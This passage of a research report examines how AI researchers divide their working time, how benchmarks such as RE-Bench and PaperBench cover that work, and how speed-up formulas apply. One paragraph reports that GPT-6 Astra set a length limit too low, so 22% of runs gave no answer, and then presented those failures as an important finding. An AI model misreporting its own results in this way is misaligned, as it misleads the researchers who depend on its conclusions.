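| G | 1.3 | 11 | 14 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Person A accounts for about half of the 600 hours, so an average over all the hours would mostly describe one unusual worker. A writes detailed plans, lets agents run, sometimes for three hours or more, and often has over ten sessions open. Someone who works this way and checks in every few minutes will fill almost every window, so the estimate of 11 hours a day is probably too high. The other six spent between one and four hours with Claude Code on the days they used it, so most of a normal working day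 is not recorded in these logs. They may have spent the rest of the day in meetings, reading, or using a different AI tool.

To calculate the time savings factor, METR used a language model to estimate, from a summary of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work without AI. METR then divided that estimate by the attended time. Allowing for sampling error, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR regards them as a soft upper limit on how much more productive AI made these people.

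One reason is that people give agents work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, three and a half were work of this kind, and they made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken without AI. Suppose that ten hours with an agent produce what would have taken 100 hours by hand. The speedup is a factor of 10, but if 47 of the 100 hours are for work nobody would have done by hand, the ten hours replaced only 53 hours of work.

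The transcripts also contain only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, presumably because they expected it to do well. The model's time estimates were probably too high. They assumed a general engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do tasks they specialise in, and the model tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining. In most of the 34 cases where a person had also made an estimate, the model's was longer.

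The factor is only a soft upper limit because some errors can make it too low. Quick messages, for example, inflate the attended time, which lowers the factor. Someone could also gain more from AI on tasks outside Claude Code, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

METR has since tried controlling attended time instead of estimating it. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular use). METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models. People using the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design measures human time properly, but it compares two AI models on one engineering task and doesn't cover the rest of the working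 week.

### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI used a method similar to METR's to study 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each change that went into the code, three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided it evenly among the days the contributor worked on the change. In the second quarter of 2026, the daily total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributors' working days, compared with 2% a year earlier.

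The 2% represents about two days out of only 101 working days. The share was 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.0% in the fourth, with over 400 days in each, then rose to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The rise was therefore probably larger and more sudden than it appears in the headline comparison, which fits Karpathy's remark that coding agents barely worked before December 2025.

The estimated hours are much less certain than their trend. For the typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so many days near the 24-hour line could fall on either side of it. Epoch AI also treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The study did not measure how long engineers spent prompting or supervising the AI. A day with 30 hours' worth of code could have taken an engineer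 two hours of prompting or 14 hours of constant supervision.

OpenAI's records show an even steeper rise in what agents produce. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured this output in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

Researchers can't have increased their reading by the same factor. A researcher who spent ten minutes a day reading everything her AI tools wrote in November would need more than eight hours a day to read 50 times as much at the same pace. She must be reading a much smaller share, although much of what agents write is intermediate work that nobody needs to read. Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI's heaviest users as delegating, monitoring, reviewing and coordinating several streams of work, but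 token counts don't show how long they spend on each.

### Two projects with records of human hours

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* describes a ten-day project in February 2026 in which agents wrote all the multiple-choice questions. The researcher worked about 80 hours and spent 42 of them (52.5%) on pipeline work, such as building and testing scripts that converted textbooks, matched them to questions and ran the generation. The researcher spent another 12 hours designing the evaluation and analysing the results, and 8 checking the output and interpreting the findings.

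The hours are rounded. For example, the paper places the framing of the problem and the data work in the first two days, or 16 hours at eight hours a day, but assigns 18 hours to them. A two-hour error wouldn't change the ranking. A bigger problem is that pipeline work includes some checking. If a quarter of it were checking what agents had done, checking would rise from 8 hours to 18.5, or from 10% to 23% of the project.

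The paper estimates that a doctoral student working without agents would have needed about six months, with eight of the 26 weeks spent writing and reviewing questions. On that estimate, writing and reviewing questions went from the largest part of the job to almost none of it, and pipeline work took its place. But the six-month figure is a guess made afterwards, and it includes writing up the results, which isn't a category in the breakdown of the 80 hours.

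*From Experiments to Decisions* estimates human time from the 483 messages that one person sent to agents during a project. The project was a competition to write very small programs, plus some follow-up research, and lasted about 265 hours of elapsed time. The paper assigns each message a number of minutes for thinking and typing, depending on the kind of message, and adds time for reading the agent's previous answer. It counts overlapping time only once.

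| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and typing, to direct agents' work | 0.75 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Thinking and typing, to design or correct something | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Reading speed, words per minute | 300 | 200 | 120 |
| Part of each answer read | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Maximum reading time per answer | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
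| **Total human time** | **6.8 hours** | **24.1 hours** | **60.0 hours** |

With these assumptions, a 1,200-word answer takes one, three or ten minutes to read. All three are plausible, since people skim some answers and study others. The person's attended time was therefore between 3% and 23% of elapsed time, and the paper has no direct observations to narrow the range. A simpler method, which adds up the gaps between messages and ignores long ones, gives 8 to 51 hours depending on the longest gap it counts.

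The estimate of how those hours divide among activities is even less reliable. About 31% of the messages directed agents' work, and only 12% designed or corrected something. In the middle scenario, each type still accounts for roughly seven and a half hours of thinking and typing, before removing overlaps, because the paper assumes that a design message takes eight minutes and a message directing agents takes three. The messages were also difficult to sort. A review of 49 of them, mostly chosen because they were long or ambiguous, changed the category of 30.

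The project took so little human time partly because the person steered the process and left agents to check individual solutions. This was fairly safe because the competition scored programs automatically. A researcher who has to vouch for a surprising result would probably need to read more.

### Newer polls and an outside assessment

AI companies also report small staff surveys in the system cards they publish with new models. According to METR, the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each include a survey of fewer than 20 people, and the card for Claude Mythos includes a Slack poll of 130. These surveys cover productivity, not how staff divide their week. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic appears to claim a fourfold gain without making the details clear to the public. The details matter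 because a fourfold gain in speed on selected tasks would be unremarkable compared with the results of METR's survey, but a fourfold gain in the value of everything employees do would be extraordinary.

A METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 has had the best access so far. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team used employee surveys, staffing data and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The team does not seem to have published a breakdown of employees' time.

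### Which activities have grown

Researchers almost certainly spend more time prompting than they used to, since few did much of it before language models could write useful code. Transcripts from seven METR staff indicate that six of them spent between one and four hours working with one agent on the days they used it, including at least some of their reading. Researchers at AI companies may now spend more, because these transcripts predate most of the rise in use that Johnston and colleagues found at OpenAI.

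Coordinating several agents has also become more common, but it may still take up much time for only a minority. In METR's January data, only one person averaged more than two agents at once. Five months later, Johnston and colleagues found that just over 10% of Codex users ran three or more at once at some point in a week. Their sample includes users outside OpenAI, and the share is probably higher among OpenAI's researchers.

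The evidence on reviewing is mixed, and the largest studies cover software developers rather than researchers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Longer reviews don't always take more working time, since a change can spend most of its review waiting for someone to open it, but the extra comments and revisions must have taken some work.

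Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found almost the opposite among 669 developers on shared code projects. After projects began using agents, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Developers' coding effort stayed about the same, while their descriptions of code changes became 77% longer. The findings may differ because firms insist on more careful reviews than these projects do. Awan's comparison group may also have used AI without leaving a trace in the project records, which would hide some of AI's effect.

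Both studies cover formal reviews of code changes, but much of a researcher's checking happens earlier, when she reads an agent's answer and decides whether to believe it. Liao and colleagues found that academic scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, for example to have something clarified, checked or revised. The evidence on staff at AI companies comes mostly from interviews, in which many engineers described a shift from writing code to managing AI systems. These staff probably spend more time checking than they did before agents, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

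Researchers can spend more hours reviewing work in total but less time on each piece. If an agent triples the amount of code a researcher produces and she doubles her review time from three hours a week to six, each piece gets a third less review time than before.

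## Whether AI research benchmarks test the work that takes the time

Benchmarks are the usual way to judge which parts of a researcher's week AI could take over. Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and neglect work such as generating research ideas and deciding which to pursue. In 2024, when engineering filled much of the week, such benchmarks tested a large part of what researchers did. They probably test less of it now that agents write much of the code, and they have never tested meetings or most reading and writing.

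### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the part of researchers' working time that falls on activities a benchmark tests. Benchmarks usually test only some of the work within an activity, so the calculation needs two numbers for each one:

C = Σ sₐfₐ

Here sₐ is the share of time spent on activity *a*, and fₐ is the fraction of that activity that the benchmark tests. The table applies the formula to an invented week and an invented benchmark.

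| Activity | Time share | Fraction tested | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 35% | 80% | 28 points |
| Data work | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Launching and monitoring runs | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| Analysis | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Reading | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Writing | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Meetings | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **37.5%** |

The benchmark tests some of the work in three of the seven activities. Those three take up 60% of the week, but the benchmark covers only 37.5% of the working time.

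The fractions in the third column are judgments, and coverage depends heavily on them. Someone who thought the benchmark tested 50% of coding instead of 80% would get a coverage of 27%. Coverage also depends on how a person divides their time. For a manager who spends 10% of her time on coding, 5% on runs and 10% on analysis, the same benchmark covers 13.5%.

Coverage can also fall because AI has become good at what the benchmark tests. Suppose agents reduce the researcher's coding from 35% of her week to 15%, and she spends the 20% this frees instructing them and checking their work. If the benchmark doesn't test instructing or checking, its coverage drops from 37.5% to 21.5%.

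The invented week has no row for planning because this researcher plans while coding and in meetings, as Owen's interviewees often seemed to, so the formula can't show whether a benchmark tests planning. The formula also leaves out how well AI does on the test. An agent that scores 50% on this benchmark may save the researcher less than half of the 37.5% of her week that the benchmark covers, since a half-finished program may save her no time.

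### RE-Bench

METR built RE-Bench to compare AI agents with human experts on the same seven research engineering tasks (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024). One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model without changing its results. Another is to repair a language model whose internal representations of words have been scrambled. A third is to predict the best settings for a training run from much smaller runs.

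Each task comes with a starting solution that works badly and a program that calculates a score. The starting solution counts as 0 and a strong solution by the task's author counts as 1, so a better solution can score above 1. The overall result is a plain average of the seven task scores. Two of the tasks are about making code run faster, so this kind of work gets 29% of the weight, regardless of how much of a researcher's week it takes.

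Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the author's solution in 24%. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

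These agents used models from 2024, and the experts have probably lost their lead since. METR's original "time horizon" plot tracked the length of tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long they took people. This length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even if it had doubled only every eight months, it would have grown eightfold in the two years since RE-Bench came out.

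RE-Bench tests a small version of the research loop as well as coding. Experts and agents had to think of possible improvements, try them, and decide from the results what to do next. But somebody else had already chosen the problem, written the starting code and defined success, all of which the researcher with the data filter had to do herself before she could begin. RE-Bench also has no colleagues to consult, no paper to write and no runs that last for weeks.

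### PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* tests whether an agent can reproduce the main results of a machine learning paper without using the authors' code. It covers 20 papers that ICML chose for special presentation in 2024. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) worked with the papers' authors to break each reproduction into a tree of progressively smaller requirements, with 8,316 individually gradable items across all 20 papers.

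The items come in three kinds. Some check whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and the rest whether the results match the paper's. Every branch of the tree has a weight, and the score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. For example, take an invented paper with a main experiment (weight 3) and a side experiment (weight 1). Within the main experiment, the code has a weight of 2, running it has 1, and matching the results has 2. If an agent writes the code for the main experiment correctly but can't get it to run, that branch scores 2/5, or 40%. If it reproduces the side experiment perfectly, the total is

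(3 × 40% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 55%

The weights reflect how much each part matters to the paper's contribution. Measuring how much of researchers' working time the benchmark covers would require weights based on hours, which can be very different. For example, a paper's central idea may take an afternoon to program, while getting an old dataset into the right format may take a week and add almost nothing to the score.

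When PaperBench was released in 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers that the benchmark asks agents to replicate, doctoral students in machine learning reached 41% in 48 hours, in the best of three attempts, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1 model. Like the RE-Bench results, these results are for agents that are now several generations old.

Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version that grades only the code, without running it. o1 scored about 43% on that version, compared with 24% on the full benchmark in a similar set-up. Dropping the other two kinds of item made the test less like research and raised the score, so it matters which version a reported score comes from.

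Reproducing a paper also leaves out much of the work its authors did. The agent starts with an idea that is known to work and a description of the experiments that demonstrate it. The authors may have spent months on versions that failed, and the rubric covers none of that work.

### Comparing the two benchmarks

The table compares the two benchmarks on the activities of the invented week.

| Activity | Time share | RE-Bench | PaperBench |
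|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 35% | Improving code that already works | Writing a whole project from a description |
| Data work | 10% | Very little | Preparing the data the paper used |
| Launching and monitoring runs | 10% | Short runs on a few processors | Short runs that have to finish |
| Analysis | 15% | Deciding what to try next | Mostly getting results that match |
| Reading | 8% | Very little | One paper, in detail |
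| Writing | 7% | None | None to speak of |
| Meetings | 15% | None | None |

An upper limit on how much of the work a benchmark covers is easier to defend than an exact figure, because it doesn't require guessing how much of each activity the benchmark tests. If RE-Bench fully tested coding, runs and analysis, it would cover 60% of the invented week. PaperBench also involves some data work and reading, so it could cover at most 78%.

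The true figures must be a good deal lower. Neither benchmark includes work like looking after a job on a thousand GPUs, and reading one assigned paper is a small part of keeping up with a field. PaperBench's higher ceiling doesn't make it the better test of analysis, because an agent that matches a published number has shown less understanding than one that works out for itself why a change made a model worse.

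### Eight researchers' verdicts on two sample tasks

Owen reasoned that solving a set of test tasks would have little impact on AI R&D if the tasks covered only a small part of the real work. The 2024 interviews therefore included two sample tasks from benchmarks then under development. The first was to replace the attention mechanism in an existing language model with sparse attention, fine-tune the model and measure its performance. The second was to find a fault that made a program run GPU operations in the wrong order.

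Owen asked how AI R&D would change if agents could run experiments and debug on their own. Five of the eight interviewees expected a significant acceleration from agents that could carry out well-defined experiments, and six expected one from agents that could debug. The sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful.

Three interviewees doubted that the first ability would change much. They mainly objected that real research depends on harder and more open-ended work, and that agents might be too unreliable to help. One interviewee explained that if an agent tries a new method and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. She may then have to repeat the experiment to find out.

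The doubts about debugging concerned the choice of bug. The sample bug produces a recognisable error, but with the worst bugs the program finishes without one, and the researcher notices only that the results can't be right. One sceptic thought that an agent able to find those would be "infinitely more useful". Others replied that help with easy bugs would still be valuable, because these also slow people down.

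The two interviewees who were most pessimistic about automation in general also expected the least from agents that could solve these tasks. Owen suggests that they may have agreed with the others about what AI would soon be able to do, and disagreed only about how useful those abilities would be. In that case, better scores on such benchmarks wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of the ability the interviewees were judging. An agent might solve the sparse attention task because its training data contained something very similar. For this reason, four interviewees wanted many variations of each task, such as different bugs in programs of different sizes. Five suggested measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools. This would avoid having to choose representative tasks, but it runs into the difficulties METR had with its second trial.

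They also named time-consuming work that the two tasks leave out:

- watching training runs and adjusting them
- reproducing errors that appear only some of the time
- creating datasets and choosing what goes into them
- communicating with other people and setting priorities

Two people stressed the work of organising training across many machines, but nobody proposed a concrete test for it. One thought researchers should first track their time, then build tests around the problems that take up most of it. This is close to choosing tasks by how much they add to coverage, and tracking researchers' time, as GovAI proposes, would supply the data.

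### Tasks from a real job

Another way to build a test is to take its tasks from a job. In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the researchers behind the organization's task list, proposed picking tasks that people do regularly at work, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as AI improves. Ho tried this with his own job, and the agents failed every task.

Taking tasks from real jobs doesn't guarantee that a test is realistic. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work outside programming. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks rise. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job. Employees often also have to work out what the task is and who has the information they need.

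Epoch AI's larger test of its own work tries to include some of this. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

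*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the percentage of rubric items their work satisfies, using the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. Epoch AI would consider a task fit to automate only if a model scored 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, in time or in difficulty. The models may have satisfied the easier items, and a person would still have had to reject or revise every piece of work.

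The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. This one setting made the conclusion wrong, but the program otherwise ran, so a benchmark that checked only whether the code worked could have missed the mistake.

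Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A top score on ordinary benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a model can do this work well enough for people to delegate it.

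According to Hong and colleagues, testing AI on tasks like these takes more work than most standard benchmarks do. PaperBench saves labour by using a language model as its judge. Starace and colleagues checked this judge against human grading and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). But the judge mostly checks whether narrow requirements have been met, which is easier than deciding whether a report makes the right point.

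Epoch AI's staff study AI, but few of their tasks resemble training a large model. Their graphic design tasks are largely irrelevant as a test of machine learning research. The tasks that involve designing research and writing short reports are more useful because they require planning, interpretation and writing, which RE-Bench and PaperBench barely test.

The average score doesn't estimate a share of the working week either, because Epoch AI didn't weight the tasks by the hours they take. The test also leaves out chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but an estimate of how much of a job AI can do would have to count them.

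A test could weight tasks by the time they take by drawing them from random moments of working time. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week consists of one 20-hour task and 20 one-hour tasks, and AI can do all the short tasks but not the long one. If the test draws tasks at random from a list of all 21, it will find that AI can do about 95% of them. If it instead picks random hours and uses whatever task the researcher was doing at the time, it will draw the long task half the time and find a success rate of 50%, which is the share of her time spent on tasks AI can do. Experience sampling would supply such a sample with little extra effort.

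### How much weight coding deserves

There is a good argument for benchmarks that concentrate on coding. All eight of Owen's interviewees found engineering and debugging time-consuming, and three suggested prioritising tests of labour-intensive work that AI might soon take over. In the invented week, a test of all coding and nothing else would have 35% coverage, compared with 15% for a perfect test of reading and writing. Code is also much easier to grade than ideas, so the same budget buys a larger and more reliable test.

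But ease of grading can distort a test even within coding. METR (2025) judged an agent's work on real open-source projects both by automatic tests and by manual review. METR wanted to explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take people about an hour, while developers in its trial were slower with AI on tasks of similar length. It hypothesizes that AI is much better at work a program can check, and that people often need work a program can't check, such as code a colleague can understand. If so, a benchmark that seems to test 80% of coding may test only the checkable part of that 80%.

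The stronger objection to weighting by time is that some short activities decide whether a project succeeds. The researcher with the data filter might spend half an hour choosing her comparison and 30 hours programming it. The choice would get less than 2% of the weight, although a bad one would waste all 30 hours. One of Owen's interviewees said that an uninteresting topic largely determines how the rest of the project will go.

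Recent tests suggest that AI is weaker at some of these short activities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result would have shown up on a coding benchmark, even one with high coverage.

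Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two ideas is easier than producing a good one, and researchers need to do both. Still, the experiment shows that research judgment can be tested against clear right answers if someone has already run the experiments that compare the ideas.

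A benchmark could avoid the argument about weights by reporting a separate result for each activity instead of a single total. Readers could then weight the results for their own purposes. A company that wants to know how many hours of work AI could take over would weight them by time, while one that worries about AI choosing research directions with little human involvement would look at planning first.

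Dividing research into human activities may also be a mistake. People plan carefully partly because each experiment takes them days to program. An agent that can program five experiments in an hour may do better to run all five than to choose carefully among them. RE-Bench's agents already worked somewhat like this in 2024. They could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and they did best when they made many short attempts and kept the best result. Giving agents and people the same eight hours made the comparison clear, but it didn't reflect how people would choose to use the agents.

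This approach works on RE-Bench because a failed attempt takes little time and compute. If each attempt needs a week on hundreds of GPUs, the agent too has to choose carefully which ones to run, and a test of planning becomes relevant again.

An alternative is to test only the final result and leave the method to the agent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents InnovationEval, a benchmark in which agents try to discover a new machine learning technique. It compares the improvement from their technique with that from a technique in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the first version, the published technique trains a model using its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved at most 15% of its gain, so if the published technique had raised a test score by 20 points, theirs would have raised it by at most three. Even with thousands of dollars' worth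 of GPU time, many cheap attempts didn't make up for the lack of a good enough idea.

This comparison is harsher than it looks because the paper's technique is a published success. Most ideas that researchers try probably lead to little or nothing, so an agent that falls short of the technique may still do as well as a typical researcher with the same budget. The comparison also uses only one technique, and another might give a very different percentage.

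A test of the final result also does little to show what went wrong. An agent that gains 15% may have had a poor idea, had a good idea but introduced a bug, or misread an early experiment and abandoned the right approach. To find out which, evaluators have to go through its records and judge its planning, coding and analysis separately, which means dividing the work into activities again.

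## What time shares imply for the speed of research

Time shares limit how much AI can speed up research, because making one activity faster doesn't shorten the others. The calculated speed-up depends on whether the shares were measured before or after researchers began using AI. If AI makes coding four times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.6 times as fast when coding took half the week before AI, and 2.5 times as fast when coding takes half the week with AI. Neither figure measures how much more valuable the research becomes or accounts for the supply of computing power.

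### One formula for each week

Let *s* be the share of a researcher's hours that went to coding before AI, and suppose AI makes coding *k* times as fast. The same work now takes 1 − s of the old week for everything else and s/k for coding, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a task took half of a 40-hour week before AI, and AI makes it four times faster (k = 4), the same week's work takes 20 + 5 = 25 hours, an overall speedup of 40/25 = 1.6.

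The with-AI formula starts from *a*, the share of hours that goes to coding now. Without AI, that coding would take k times as long and everything else would take the same time, so the total speed-up is

(1 − a) + a·k

METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four in meetings. If the coding would have taken four times as long without AI, the same day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of eight, so AI made her 2.5 times as fast overall.

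The formulas agree once the shares describe the same week. Without AI, METR's researcher would have spent 16 of her 20 hours on coding, or 80%. In general,

s = a·k / ((1 − a) + a·k)

Putting 80% into the before-AI formula also gives 1/(0.2 + 0.8/4) = 2.5. The researcher with the 40-hour week now codes for 5 of her 25 hours, or 20%, so the with-AI formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

The faster coding becomes, the more it matters which week the half share describes.

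| Coding becomes | Half the week before AI | Half the week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.0 | 50.5 |

Computer scientists once had the same confusion about machines with many processors. The before-AI formula is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl used in 1967 to argue that extra processors would help little if part of a program had to run on one. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors and proposed, in effect, the with-AI formula. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two are the same law with the shares measured differently. In Shi's example, a program on ten processors spends 60% of its running time on steps that only one processor can do. Using 60% in Amdahl's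 formula gives a speed-up of 1.6, but the correct figure is 4.6. The formula requires the share of time those steps would take on a single processor, which is 13%, and with that share it gives 4.6.

Anyone surveying researchers therefore has to specify whether they should describe a week with AI or without it. Someone who reports in 2026 that coding takes half of a typical week is probably describing a week with AI. The coding hours also have to include time spent prompting the agent and checking its code, or k will be too high.

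### Adding blocked time

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 50 spent coding and 50 spent waiting for training runs. If coding becomes ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Waiting then takes up 91% of the project. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, only twice as fast as the original 100.

Her total output could still rise tenfold, even though each project would be only 1.8 times faster. Before AI, she could have finished two projects every 100 hours by coding for one while the other's runs were going. Each project now needs only five hours of her attention, so in principle she could finish 20 in the same time. She would also need ten times as much computing power and would have to keep track of many projects at once. This example assumes that waiting took up half of each project's time before AI. That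 share is invented, because cluster logs record how long jobs run, not how long people are blocked.

### New tasks of lower value

Both formulas compare the time needed for a fixed list of tasks, but people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) imagines an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. If AI halves the time for a code change and she still spends four hours on documents and four on code, she produces four documents and eight code changes.

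Her old tasks would take six hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.33, while her new ones would have taken 12 hours without it, a speed-up of 1.5. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it has risen by a factor of 1.41, which is between the two speed-ups.

Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value always lies between these two speed-ups. The engineer could have kept her old mix of tasks and done more of it, so the new mix must be worth at least as much. She could also have chosen the new mix before AI but didn't, so the speed-up on the new mix overstates her gain. If coding takes half the week both before and after AI becomes available and k is 4, the gain in value is therefore between 1.6 and 2.5. The square-root rule would put it at 2.

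The range is almost useless for work that people hardly did before AI. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, describes spending five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would take eight hours by hand. The with-AI formula gives a speed-up of about 2 for the whole day. This figure is wrong because it implies that literature reviews took half of Cunningham's working time before AI. If they had taken five minutes a day then too, the before-AI formula would give a speed-up of 1.01.

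METR's staff use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. In one example from *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), one of the two economists started building apps for his own use once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but he had written essentially none before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. Tasks like this help explain why respondents to METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value.

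The ranking also depends on people knowing how much AI helps and choosing their tasks accordingly. The developers in METR's trial misjudged how much it helped, so the ranking could fail in practice. Time shares can also hide a change of tasks within an activity. Coding might take half the week in both periods, but much of the code in the later period could be for dashboards that nobody would have written by hand.

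### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its codebase as in 2024. Anthropic considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a time share to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. In the simplest version, output is

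code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With β at a half and no speed-up in other work, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research.

If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because even instant coding would only let researchers do twice as much of everything else. Either the extra code partly replaces other work, or much of it contributes little. Kwa allows for some of both and settles on about 2.5. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa had relied too heavily on one measure. If AI's code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, and the gain in research would be only about 1.6 times.

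The half share is a guess too. Kwa chose it because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. A share of 30% would give 1.9 times the research and a share of 70% would give 4.3 times, so a proper measurement of researchers' time before AI would have been very useful. Measuring the current share would help show how easily code replaces other work. Depending on the answer, coding could now take anywhere from 17% to 83% of the week across the cases Kwa considers most relevant.

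### Overlap, understanding and direction

Coding is harder to separate from other work than the formulas imply, because some of Owen's interviewees planned their experiments while writing code. Suppose a researcher spent half her week coding, but a third of that time went to decisions that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes the rest of her coding four times as fast, only a third of her week is affected, and her total speed-up is 1.33 instead of 1.6.

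Writing code can also help a researcher understand her results. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A speed-up estimate should therefore include the time spent catching up with an agent's work. Suppose coding took half the old week and becomes ten times faster, but understanding the agent's work adds 15% of the old week. The overall speed-up is then 1/(0.5 + 0.05 + 0.15), or about 1.4, compared with 1.8 without the catch-up time.

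The most serious omission from time shares is probably how well researchers choose what to work on. If better choices raised a researcher's success rate from one project in four to one in two, she would get twice as many useful results from the same hours. If agents let her run twice as many projects but her success rate halved because she chose them less well, she would get no more useful results than before. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 15 of the 25 researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficult part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both.

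Some evidence suggests that AI can improve these choices. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the suggestion from its best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Avoiding a wrong turn could save days, but the share of time spent on planning wouldn't show that.

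### Five researchers on 900 times the labour

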